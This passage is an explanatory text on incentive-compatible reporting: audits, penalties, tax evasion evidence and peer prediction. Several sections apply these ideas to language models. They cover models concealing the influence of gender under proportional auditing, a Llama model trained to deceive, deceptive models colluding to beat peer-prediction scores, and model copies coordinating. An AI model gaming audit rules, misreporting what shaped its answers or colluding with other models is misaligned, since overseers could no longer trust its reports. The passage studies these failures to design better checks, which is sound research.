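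The client can reduce the problem by using separate error rates for separate kinds of task. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) analyses labels whose error rates vary from case to case. In the notation used here, the chance of a pass in case $x$ is $(1-e_1(x))\,p(x) + e_0(x)\,(1-p(x))$. A client who knows that the colleague passes 70 per cent of violations in contracts with annexes can use that figure whenever there is an annex. Liu and Chen also discuss rates that vary by task and argue that the average rates are enough to keep truth the best report. That holds only if the reporter can't tell which tasks the check handles badly. Separate rates correct only for features of the task that the client can see, and not for what only the answerer knows, such as which pages it left unread.

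## Checking a random sample of reports

An answerer who knows which omissions the junior colleague overlooks can safely deny them. The client can remove that advantage by choosing some summaries at random after the reports are in and comparing each with its full contract. The client then catches the omission of a deadline in the scanned annex as often as an overlong summary. The answerer knows only the audit rate $a$, the probability that the client checks a given report against the truth.

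If the client pays the score after an audit and nothing otherwise, every report's expected score is multiplied by the audit rate $a$. As with outcomes that are observed at a fixed rate, the truthful report still has the highest expected score, but the honesty margin shrinks to $a\,D(p,r)$. With the Brier score and an audit rate of 5 per cent, an answerer who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses 0.002 on average, compared with 0.04 if every report were audited.

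The client can restore the margin by paying twenty times the score after each audit, but this makes payments more variable. For a truthful answerer with belief 0.7, the standard deviation of one payment rises from 0.18 to 1.23. It now takes about 944 reports, instead of 21, for the standard error of the average payment to fall to 0.04, the amount that the lie costs. The client audits only about 47 of those 944 reports.

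The audit rate can vary with the task, as long as it doesn't depend on the report. For example, a client can audit long contracts more often than short ones, because the answerer can't change a contract's length by changing the report. Under the same condition, adding a constant to the score doesn't affect the answerer's incentives, since every report on a given task has the same chance of earning it.

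### When a false claim pays

So far the answerer has had nothing at stake except the score. A yes-or-no claim often brings a gain of its own. Suppose the client pays 40 euros more for a summary that the answerer certifies as compliant. Call this gain $g$. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that an audit of a false certificate exposes it, and let $F$ be the penalty for a certificate that the client finds to be false, including any money the client takes back. An answerer who knows that the summary violates the instruction gains $g$ by certifying it and expects to lose $a\,d\,F$. Lying doesn't pay if

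$$a\,d\,F > g.$$

With an audit rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 80 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $40/(0.05 \times 0.8) = 1{,}000$ euros. The table gives the minimum for other rates.

| Audit rate | Penalty needed if audits expose 80% of false claims | Penalty needed if they expose 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| 5% | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| 25% | €200 | €400 |
| 100% | €50 | €100 |

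A client can audit less if it fines more, but there is usually a limit on the penalty. If the largest penalty is withholding a fee of 200 euros, the client has to audit at least a quarter of all certificates, even with a detection rate of 80 per cent.

The condition also covers only answerers who are certain of a violation. One who thinks compliance has probability $p$ expects to lose $(1-p)\,a\,d\,F$ by certifying, and so certifies whenever

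$$p > 1 - \frac{g}{a\,d\,F}.$$

At an audit rate of 5 per cent, a penalty of 2,000 euros puts this cut-off at 0.5. A client who wants certificates only from answerers who are at least 90 per cent sure has to set the penalty at 10,000 euros. With a penalty that large, the auditor's mistakes become important. If an audit wrongly condemns a compliant summary more than 8 per cent of the time, an answerer who is certain of having complied expects to lose more than 40 euros by saying so, and does better to falsely report a violation.

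### Self-reporting in law

Law enforcement faces a version of this problem in which the violation itself carries a penalty. For example, a factory that has spilled chemicals can report the spill to the regulator or keep quiet. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds this choice to the standard economic model, in which an authority catches violators with some probability and fines them.

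If $s$ is the sanction for an admitted violation, a violator who cares only about the expected cost comes forward when

$$s \le a\,d\,F,$$

which says that admission costs no more than silence does on average. Suppose the fine for a spill is 50,000 euros and the regulator finds one spill in ten. Silence then costs 5,000 euros on average. If the regulator accepts 5,000 euros from any factory that reports its own spill, a factory has no reason to hide one, and spilling is as expensive as before. A lower sanction would also bring confessions, but it would make spills cheaper. At a sanction of zero, every factory would report and none would have a financial reason to be careful.

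Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The authority saves resources because it doesn't have to detect people who have already come forward, and violators face less risk because they accept a guaranteed sanction instead of risking a large one. The client's certificate fits the same inequality, with the 40 euros that an honest answerer forgoes as the sanction for admission.

The scheme needs a regulator who keeps investigating factories that do not confess. If every violator confesses, these investigations find nothing, but a regulator who stops them for that reason reduces the expected cost of silence to zero. Violators who know they are unlikely to be caught will also stay silent. A factory that knows its chance of discovery is 2 per cent, for example, expects silence to cost 1,000 euros and will not pay 5,000 to confess.

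### Evidence from tax returns

Income tax provides the largest body of data on self-reports that the recipient mostly doesn't verify. Employers, banks and pension funds separately report some kinds of income to the tax authority, which can then compare the two reports without sending an auditor, so $a\,d$ is in effect close to 1 for that income. The authority often has only the owner's report of a small business's takings.

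The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, estimates misreporting from audits of a representative sample of returns. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) give these rates, measured as the income people understated, less what they overstated, as a share of what they should have reported:

| Kind of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Wages, which employers report and withhold tax from | 1% |
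| Income with substantial third-party reporting but no withholding, such as interest and pensions | 6% |
| Income with little or no third-party reporting, such as sole traders' profits and rents | 55% |

The rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016, and the projections for 2022 assume that behaviour has not changed since. These are still the latest official figures because the IRS has not published the update it had planned for autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

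The deterrence condition predicts this pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chance of discovery. Sole traders also have more complicated accounts than employees, and some of the 55 per cent is error.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes a Danish experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of audits. The tax authority took a sample of more than 40,000 filers, thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half alone. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers from both halves. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties reported and substantial for income that only the filer reported. Both past audits and threatening letters raised the income that people self-reported, and letters that announced a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. Neither affected income that third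 parties reported, where filers had little room to lie. Since the tax authority assigned audits and letters at random, differences between employees and sole traders can't explain these effects.

### Letting the report decide who gets audited

A client with time for only a few audits may want to spend them on the most confident reports, where a false assurance would do the most harm. Suppose the client audits each report with probability $r$, so that a report of 0.9 attracts an audit nine times in ten, and charges the Brier loss after an audit. The expected loss is

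$$r\,[\,(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)\,].$$

An answerer can reduce its expected penalty to zero by reporting $r = 0$, whatever it believes. A truthful report at $p = 0.7$ gives an average penalty of 0.147. Every answerer now does best by claiming that failure is certain, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

Now suppose the client pays one point minus the Brier loss for each audited report. With a fixed audit rate, the added point would not change which report is best. Here the audit rate depends on the report, and an audit can now earn the answerer points instead of losing them. An answerer with belief 0.7 does best by reporting 1, which earns 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.55 for the truth. The added point makes the answerer overstate the belief instead of understating it.

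If the client audits a report $r$ at rate $a(r)$ and adds a constant $C$ to the score, the constant adds $C\,a(r)$ to the expected payment. This amount is the same for every report if the audit rate is fixed. If the rate depends on the report, the constant acts as a bonus or a fine for being audited, and it can easily outweigh the score. The Brier penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while the change in the audit rate is roughly proportional to its size. So even if the audit rate depends only weakly on the report, some small misreport usually raises the expected payment.

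### Which parts of the input mattered?

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for language models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor (a separate part of the input) influenced the answer. The verifier tests a factor by replacing it and asking the question again. The true influence $v_j$ of factor $j$ is the probability that such a replacement changes the answer.

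The verifier estimates $v_j$ from $n$ replacements, three by default, and charges the squared difference between the model's rating $r_j$ and the share of replacements that changed the answer. Since that share varies by chance, even a correct rating has an expected loss of $c_j = v_j(1-v_j)/n$. Each test costs money, so the verifier can audit only about $k$ of the $m$ factors. If it audits them in proportion to their ratings, the model's expected loss is

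$$\sum_j a_j\,[\,(r_j - v_j)^2 + c_j\,], \qquad a_j = \frac{k\,r_j}{\sum_l r_l}.$$

A factor rated zero is never audited, so it adds no loss. Any positive rating of a factor with $v_j$ strictly between 0 and 1 risks an audit and a penalty for noise. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting incentive to rate factors zero "suppression". They illustrate it with a hiring question in which every influence is 0 or 1, but there is no noise in that case, so a zero rating only gives the same loss as a truthful one.

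A bonus $B$ for each audited factor that the model has rated above zero would stop the model from rating every factor at zero, but it would lead the model to overrate irrelevant factors. The bonus is the same added constant as before. A factor with no influence now earns $a_j(B - r_j^2)$, which is positive for any rating between zero and $\sqrt{B}$. If $B = 0.25$ and the other ratings add up to 1, the model's best rating for an irrelevant factor is about 0.27.

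The remedy that Zhang and colleagues recommend is to set aside a share $\alpha$ of the audit budget and spread it evenly, whatever the model reports. The audit rate becomes

$$a_j = \alpha\,\frac{k}{m} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{k\,r_j}{\sum_l r_l}.$$

No rating can now bring a factor's audit rate to zero, so an underrated factor is still sometimes audited, and the model is then penalized for the error. Truthful ratings provably beat complete silence once $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the influences. If $\alpha = 1$, the audit rates are fixed and truth is the unique best report.

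For smaller floors, the theorem compares the truth with complete silence and nothing else, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They also report that in their simulations truth beat every partial distortion they tested once the floor reached 10 per cent. That doesn't hold in general. Suppose a model recommends one of two job candidates. Replacing the punctuality requirement always changes the recommendation, and replacing the candidate's age changes it half the time. The verifier audits one factor per answer, with three replacements. These are the expected losses:

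| Ratings for age and punctuality | Proportional audits | 10% floor | Fixed, equal rates | 10% floor, loss divided by audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 (truth) | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0 and 1 (silent about age) | 0 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0 and 0 (silent about both) | 0 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

Complete silence is no longer advantageous once the floor reaches about 4 per cent, in line with the theorem. But with a 10 per cent floor the model still does better by concealing the influence of age than by admitting it, and this remains true until the floor exceeds about 18 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, the best rating for age is about 0.45 instead of 0.5. More replacements per factor would also help, because they reduce the noise that a truthful model is penalised for.

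The correction in the last column solves the problem completely. The verifier divides each loss by the probability of the audit, as with outcomes that surface at unequal rates, and the truth is then strictly better than any other report. The audit rate still needs a floor, because the verifier can't divide by zero. Payments are again erratic, however. In this example, a factor rated zero has a 5 per cent chance of being audited, so its loss is multiplied by twenty when an audit happens.

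### What the simulated agent and the models did

Zhang and colleagues collected answers and measured influences from five Qwen and DeepSeek language models on four sets of questions covering social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and common sense. They then computed the report that would maximize an agent's expected score in each of the 4,000 resulting cases.

Under proportional auditing, this simulated agent suppressed 36.9 per cent of the factors and rated the other 63.1 per cent truthfully. With the bonus, it inflated 63.1 per cent. Since these two shares match, the factors it rated truthfully under proportional auditing were probably those with no influence, for which the correct rating is zero, and it probably suppressed nearly all the factors that had influence. With fixed audit rates, all its ratings were truthful. With a 10 per cent floor, about 98 per cent were truthful,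 and on a subsample of 600 cases 98.4 per cent were truthful under each of the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores.

These percentages are calculated from the formulas and the measured influences, so they describe the incentive, not how any language model behaves. They also depend on the data. In the four cases that Zhang and colleagues set out in full, every measured influence is 0 or 1, and a truthful rating of such a factor carries no penalty for noise. A 10 per cent floor would probably work less well where influences take intermediate values, as with the candidate's age.

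To test how real models respond, Zhang and colleagues gave them a menu of possible reports, including the truth, zero for everything and high ratings for everything. One version listed the expected reward for each report and told the model to pick the highest. The models overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional auditing and truth under fixed audit rates. This shows that they can follow an incentive when the rewards are calculated for them, though the task required little more than finding the largest number in a list.

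In the other version, the models saw the audit rule without the rewards. They chose the truthful report much less often and adapted far less to the rule. The description of proportional auditing included the loophole that factors rated zero would almost never be audited. When the models played repeated rounds and saw their running score, proportional auditing led to more suppression than fixed rates did, and the gap was clearest in the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

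Models also gave false ratings when nobody had asked them to maximize a reward. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics and John did well, and asked who was good at mathematics. The model answered "John" and rated the influence of gender at zero, although changing the gender changed its answer. In a reading question, replacing any one of ten paragraphs changed a model's answer, but the model named only one of them as important. Zhang and colleagues interpret the second case as the model's mistake about how it works. A scored audit penalizes such a mistake as much as a lie, and it can reward an accurate report only if the model can identify what influenced its answer.

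### Violations that survive an audit

The deterrence condition multiplies the audit rate and the penalty by the detection rate. If the detection rate is zero, the expected penalty is zero, even if every report is audited and the fine is large. An average detection rate can hide violations that are never detected. If the 80 per cent in the client's example means that auditors never recognize one kind of violation in five, no penalty will deter false claims about that kind.

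Even a full check of the work can't detect some conduct. If the client also asked the answerer to read every page, and the answerer skipped one that contained no deadlines, comparing the whole summary with the contract wouldn't reveal that.

Tax auditors miss some income even though they have legal powers to examine books and records. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) acknowledges that the sample audits most likely did not find everything and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest, so the published misreporting rates depend partly on that model. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that in July 2025 the IRS was working with outside experts on a new method for estimating what the audits miss.

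In tests of language models, Zhang and colleagues replace one factor at a time, and they note that this can't detect influences that work in combination. Suppose a model relies on two paragraphs, either of which is enough to support its answer. Replacing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other remains, so the audit measures zero influence for both. A model that accurately reported relying on both paragraphs would be penalized for each.

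## Scoring reports against other reporters

An audit needs someone who can establish the truth about at least a few summaries. If nobody can, the client can ask two inspectors to read the same summary separately and pay each according to what the other says. This method is called peer prediction.

The obvious version pays both inspectors whenever they agree, which discourages surprising reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the manuscript of the 2005 article that introduced the method, describes a buyer who has a bad experience with an online seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so paying for agreement encourages the buyer to praise the seller. In the paper's numerical example, a rater who got a bad impression of a product thinks the next rater has a 54 per cent chance of getting a good one,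 so a rater paid for agreement does best by calling the product good.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and his co-authors' remedy is to treat each report as evidence about what the other reporter will say, and to score the forecast that follows from it. Suppose half of all summaries comply. A summary looks compliant to each inspector with probability 0.8 if it does comply and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the two inspectors make their mistakes independently. Both then see a compliant summary with probability $0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.365$, and a given inspector sees one with probability 0.55. Exactly one particular inspector of the two sees compliance with probability $0.55 - 0.365 = 0.185$. So the chance that the other inspector sees a compliant summary is

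$$\frac{0.365}{0.55} \approx 0.66 \quad\text{after seeing compliance,}\qquad \frac{0.185}{0.45} \approx 0.41 \quad\text{after seeing a violation.}$$

Each inspector says only "compliant" or "violation". The client turns that word into a forecast $f$ of 0.66 or 0.41 that the other will say "compliant", and pays $1-(f-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the other does say so and 0 otherwise. If the other inspector is truthful, these are the expected payments:

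| What the inspector saw | Pay for saying "compliant" | Pay for saying "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.777 | 0.713 |
| A violation | 0.694 | 0.758 |

A lie in either direction lowers the expected score by 0.064, the squared distance between the two forecasts. The inspectors don't have to calculate anything if they trust the client's arithmetic.

Miller and colleagues prove that this works whenever different observations lead to different forecasts of the other report, a condition they call stochastic relevance. Truth-telling is then a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that an inspector who expects the others to be truthful earns less on average by lying. The same limit applies to any imperfect check, and here the check is the other inspector's report.

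The payment also has to compensate the inspector for reading the summary. An inspector who says "compliant" without reading it expects a payment of 0.740, while one who reads it and reports truthfully expects 0.768 on average. If reading costs the inspector 10 euros, the client has to multiply the payments by about 350 to make reading worthwhile.

The method is demanding because the client has to know all three probabilities in the example, and the inspectors have to believe the same ones. Miller and his co-authors suggest estimating them from past ratings. If raters are likely to disagree with the estimates, the client can ask them what they believe about products in general before they see the one they will rate.

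### When everyone says "compliant"

Truth-telling is an equilibrium of this game, but there are others. Suppose both inspectors always say "compliant" without opening the summary. The client then scores a forecast of 0.66 against an event that is certain to happen, and each inspector earns $1-(1-0.66)^2 \approx 0.89$, compared with 0.78 for a truthful "compliant". An inspector who switches to "violation" earns only 0.65, so neither has a reason to change.

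Always saying "violation" is also an equilibrium, and scores 0.83. In another equilibrium, both inspectors say "violation" when they see compliance and "compliant" when they see a violation. Each inspector's report still carries information about the other's, and swapping the words scores 0.763 on average, nearly as much as the 0.768 for telling the truth.

The swap pays slightly less only because the client knows the probabilities and can tell that "violation" is reported too often. A client who doesn't know them can't rule out the swap. If a second pair of inspectors saw a violation wherever the first pair saw compliance, and vice versa, their truthful reports would look exactly like the first pair's swapped reports. A payment rule based on reports alone would pay the same in both cases, so if it pays the first pair more for truth than for swapping, it pays the second pair more for swapping.

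Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove a general version of this result. They regard such "permutation equilibria" as unnatural and risky because everyone has to coordinate on the same odd code. Their mechanism pays reporters strictly more for telling the truth than they would get in any other symmetric equilibrium (one in which all reporters use the same strategy). It rewards individuals for agreeing with reporters who have the same information, and rewards the whole group when reporters with different information disagree. Colluding reporters are tempted to agree about everything, which lowers the group's pay.

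Reporters seem unlikely to silently agree to swap words as familiar as "compliant" and "violation". They could more plausibly agree to call everything compliant, and most repairs to peer prediction are meant to make that unprofitable.

### Paying for more than chance agreement

If the inspectors read many summaries, the client can find out how often they would agree by chance. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh pay two inspectors for agreeing on a summary they both read, minus their agreement on two different summaries, each read by only one of them. Truthful inspectors agree 63 per cent of the time on a shared summary and 50.5 per cent of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.125 on average. Inspectors who always say "compliant" agree 100 per cent of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

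This assumes that the summaries are alike in advance, inspectors treat them all the same way, and there are only two possible reports. In 2016, Shnayder and co-authors extended the idea to more than two possible reports with a mechanism called correlated agreement. It pays for every pair of reports that occurs together more often than chance would predict, which might include "full compliance" from one inspector and "minor lapse" from the other. The client has to know or estimate which pairs qualify.

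Kong and Schoenebeck generalized the approach in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms that Reward Truth-Telling*. They pay reporters the mutual information between their reports,

$$I = \sum_{a,b} \Pr(a,b)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(a,b)}{\Pr(a)\Pr(b)},$$

which measures how much one report reveals about the other. Garbling a report can't increase this quantity, so truth earns at least as much as any strategy that depends only on what the reporter saw. In the example, truthful inspectors earn 0.032. If one of them reports half the violations as compliant, both earn 0.011. The client needs enough shared tasks to estimate the probabilities in the formula.

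The table shows what each payment gives a pair of inspectors who follow the same plan. In the last row, they ignore the content and say "compliant" if the summary has bullet points. We assume that half of the compliant summaries and half of the noncompliant ones have bullet points.

| What both inspectors do | Scored forecast | Agreement beyond chance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.77 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
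| Always say "compliant" | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the two words | 0.76 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Go by bullet points | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The two newer payments remove the profit from saying "compliant" every time, but they pay far more for reports based on bullet points than for truthful ones. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is general. In its model, reporters can observe both the quality the payer wants to know about and something irrelevant that is easier to see, such as an essay's length. A payer who sees only the reports, and doesn't know how either kind of observation is distributed, can't tell which one the reporters are describing. So no mechanism without that knowledge can guarantee that truth is the best-paid equilibrium. Earlier proofs had assumed that each reporter observes only one thing about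 each object.

Under Liu and Chen's dominant truth serum, which they propose alongside their surrogate scoring rules, truth is the best report whatever strategy the other reporters use, provided their reports remain informative. The method treats every other reporter, even one who lies, as an imperfect check whose error rates the client can estimate from the pattern of agreement. The guarantee requires every reporter to apply one strategy to all tasks and to make mistakes independently of the others. The client also needs an outside fact, such as that most summaries comply, because swapping the two words in every report leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. If everybody goes by bullet points, the independence assumption fails and the estimated error rates describe how well a report detects bullet points.

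Even when the incentives are right, the payments may be a poor guide to who did good work. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, a 2021 case study of students who grade each other, found that standard peer-prediction mechanisms mostly do badly at identifying it.

### Letting a later reporter stand in for the outcome

Inspectors can also report in sequence. If each one sees the earlier reports, the last inspector knows the most, and the client can use that inspector's belief in place of the outcome. Suppose an early reporter states probability $r$ and the last reporter states $p'$. The client pays

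$$p'\,S(r,1) + (1-p')\,S(r,0).$$

An early reporter who believes $p$ expects a better-informed reporter's belief to be $p$ on average. If the early reporter expected it to be higher, they should already have raised $p$. So the expected payment is the same as if the client could see the outcome, and the early reporter does best by reporting $p$.

The last reporter has nobody to be scored against and so no reason to be careful. The reporter before then can't rely on the last report, and the incentive to be careful can disappear for each earlier reporter in turn. Miller and colleagues deal with this by scoring the last few reporters against each other in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all have reported. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) instead ends the sequence at random. The market closes with some probability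 after every report, and the client pays all but a few participants according to the final prediction. The paper proves that truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

The averaging argument has a gap, however, because the last reporter has read the early report and may believe it. Suppose an early reporter believes 0.7 but claims 0.9, and the last reporter starts from 0.9 and adds one inspection of the kind described above. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration cuts the early reporter's expected loss from 0.21 to 0.11, because it has shifted the last report, which the client scores the early one against. With nine further independent inspections, this lie no longer lowers the expected loss, although a small enough exaggeration still would if reporters could state any probability. A later report can replace the outcome only if the later reporter adds a good deal of new evidence.

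### Which equilibrium people reach

Miller and his co-authors expected people to settle on the truth, since truth is the natural thing to say and raters can seldom conspire. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with more than 3,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds of a game. In each round, every player privately received one of two kinds of candy from a house that gave them out in unknown proportions, then told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on that player's claim and the others' claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

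One of the payment rules paid $1.50 to players who all named the first candy, $1.20 to players who all named the second, and an average of $0.91 to truthful players. Under rules like this, most players ended up making the same claim whatever candy they had. Other rules made unanimity unstable or unprofitable. Under one such rule, players in a unanimous group earned $0.15 each, while those in a truthful group earned $0.50. These rules stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't get them to tell the truth. In a comparison treatment without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

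The game favoured collusion in some ways, since the same people met 20 times and the instructions presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable. Telling the truth also took no more work than lying, and Gao et al. limit their warning to such cases. Where an honest report takes effort, flat pay might produce careless reports instead of truthful ones. Still, the result counts against the hope that people will find the truthful equilibrium by themselves, and the payments in this game made reports less honest than they were with no incentive.

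There is little other evidence. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also describes a randomized trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts. The average error in every group was larger than random guessing would produce, so the trial can't show much about incentives.

### Why a few spot checks may do better

Suppose the client can establish the truth for some summaries after all. It could compare an inspector's report with the truth for those summaries and with another inspector's report for the rest. Or it could compare reports only with the truth and pay a flat fee for every summary it doesn't check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for all the applicable mechanisms they know of, the first method needs more checks than the second, even though it uses more information.

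The bullet-point inspectors show why. Let the client pay for agreement beyond chance, and suppose that reading a summary costs 0.02 on the same scale. Truthful inspectors match the truth 75 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, so they earn 0.25 when the client checks. With a flat fee otherwise, reading pays once the client checks more than 8 per cent of summaries. Under the combined scheme, inspectors who go by bullet points earn 0.50 on every summary that the client doesn't check. Truth earns more than that only if the client checks at rate $a$ with

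$$0.25\,a + 0.125\,(1-a) - 0.02 > 0.50\,(1-a),$$

which requires $a$ to exceed 63 per cent.

The comparison is demanding because it requires truth-telling to be peer prediction's best-paid equilibrium, not just one of several. But when an uninformative equilibrium paid better in the candy experiment, players did gravitate towards it. Another advantage of the flat-fee scheme is that an inspector's best report doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that they and their colleagues used such a scheme for three years in a large class, with teaching assistants as the trusted graders, and that it worked well.

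They also describe a design by de Alfaro and co-authors that uses a few trusted grades to keep many student graders honest. Teaching assistants check a top layer of students, and the client scores each lower layer against the one above it. Truthful grading is the only equilibrium if the top layer has a strong enough incentive and all students know which layer they are in. So a payer should probably rely on peer prediction alone only if they have no access to the truth, and otherwise use the truth directly or anchor the peer comparisons to it.

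### Peer prediction for language models

Developers who train or evaluate language models often use another model as a judge to grade answers. A judge weaker than the model it grades may accept a convincing falsehood. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) replaces the judge's grade with a peer-prediction score.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer $A_t$ twice, once with another participant's answer $A_s$ in view and once without. The participant who wrote $A_s$ earns the improvement in the logarithmic score,

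$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t),$$

added up over all the other participants and all the experts. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how each of them tends to answer. It never has to decide which answer is right.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The expected score for honesty is the mutual information between answers, so consistently relabelling the answers can earn the same score. The theorem also assumes that each participant's report depends only on a single private answer, which excludes the influence of shared irrelevant cues such as bullet points. A second theorem drops the assumption of common beliefs. If the models' beliefs are independent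 draws from one population and differ only within limits, honesty is approximately an equilibrium once there are enough participants and experts.

For the training experiment, Qiu and his co-authors trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 false answers to make it deceptive. To reverse this, they collected 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer under peer prediction, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Llama recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, and more than when a judge chose the preferred answers, even if the judge had seven billion parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects and had known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy.

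This is good evidence that the score favours honest answers over crude lies. It is weaker evidence that the score would still do so if a model searched for ways to exploit it, because the researchers fixed the pairs before training and the model could not test new answers on the expert.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even with a hundredfold difference in size. Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on the one it is shown, which means a misleading answer lowers its writer's score more. They found the same trend with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned through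 ordinary training on human approval to mislead people.

The pattern has exceptions. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive twin on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, and the highest figure came from an expert several times larger than the participants. For a different task, predicting whether an answer is correct, these are the correlations between score and correctness:

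| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135 billion | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a large expert, peer prediction favoured wrong answers, and the largest judge did better than any of the experts. Qiu and his co-authors point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and averages over whole subjects look stronger. The average score correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A developer would therefore have to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it elsewhere, as Qiu and his co-authors also recommend.

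Collusion remains possible, and the theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone. In a group of four with a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored worse than honest ones when they were a minority, but better when they made up half or more of the group. With a much smaller expert, deceptive participants had to make up a larger share of the group before they scored better.

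### When the report is about one's own conduct

All these reporters describe something that others can also observe. In the contract, the answerer reports on its own work, and the client can try to use an inspector as the other reporter. Suppose the answerer knows for certain whether it complied. The client turns "I complied" into a forecast of 0.8 that the inspector will say "compliant", and "I did not" into a forecast of 0.3. A lie then lowers the answerer's expected score by 0.25. If the answerer gains 40 euros from claiming compliance, the client has to pay more than 160 euros per point to make honesty worthwhile.

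That calculation assumes that the answerer has no idea what this particular inspector will notice. If it does have an idea, it earns more by claiming compliance whenever it thinks the inspector is more than 55 per cent likely to say "compliant". If the missing deadline is in an annex that the inspector won't open, the answerer earns most by denying the omission, as it did with the junior colleague. Miller and his co-authors discuss the same problem with scoring employees who can guess what the boss thinks, and conclude that no scoring function can separately extract the employees' own opinions.

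One suggestion is to ask reporters for everything else they know that would help predict the other report. Here the client could ask both "did you comply?" and "will the inspector find a problem?". But once the answerer has said the inspector will find nothing, admitting a violation doesn't change the forecast of the inspector's report, so the payment gives the answerer no reason to be truthful about compliance.

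Neither an inspector nor an auditor can tell whether the answerer skipped a page without deadlines, so the inspector's report can't be used to reward the answerer for admitting it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes economic theory research done with the help of language models, includes a method that failed for the same reason. It tried to elicit honest grades by scoring each grader against a quantity independent of what the grader had observed. The internal reviewer rejected it because a grader scored this way does at least as well by always giving the same report.

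Peer prediction can therefore reward an honest self-report only if another party has seen some of the conduct, for example in a log of the pages the answerer opened. When the answerer is a language model, the cheapest witness is another copy of the same model. But copies are likely to misread the same clauses, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that their reports are accurate. If two copies always see the same thing, and each is wrong as often as the inspectors were, their payment for agreement beyond chance rises from 0.125 to 0.495 although their reports are no more accurate. Copies may also regard the same shortcuts as acceptable, or adopt the same convention without communicating, because they would reason about the payment in the same way. Witnesses from other model families would reduce the problem to the extent that they make different mistakes, but the client can't learn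 whether they do from their agreement alone.

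## Scoring answers by how surprisingly common they are

If a writer skips a page of a contract and the page contains no deadlines, no other reporter has seen anything that could confirm the skip. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method for questions whose answers only the respondent knows, such as questions about opinions, tastes and past conduct. The method doesn't require a witness to any single act, but it does require many people to answer the same question about themselves.

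Suppose the client employs 1,000 writers and asks each one, "Did you skip any page of your last contract?" Each writer answers "yes" or "no", then predicts what share of the writers will give each answer.

### The two parts of the score

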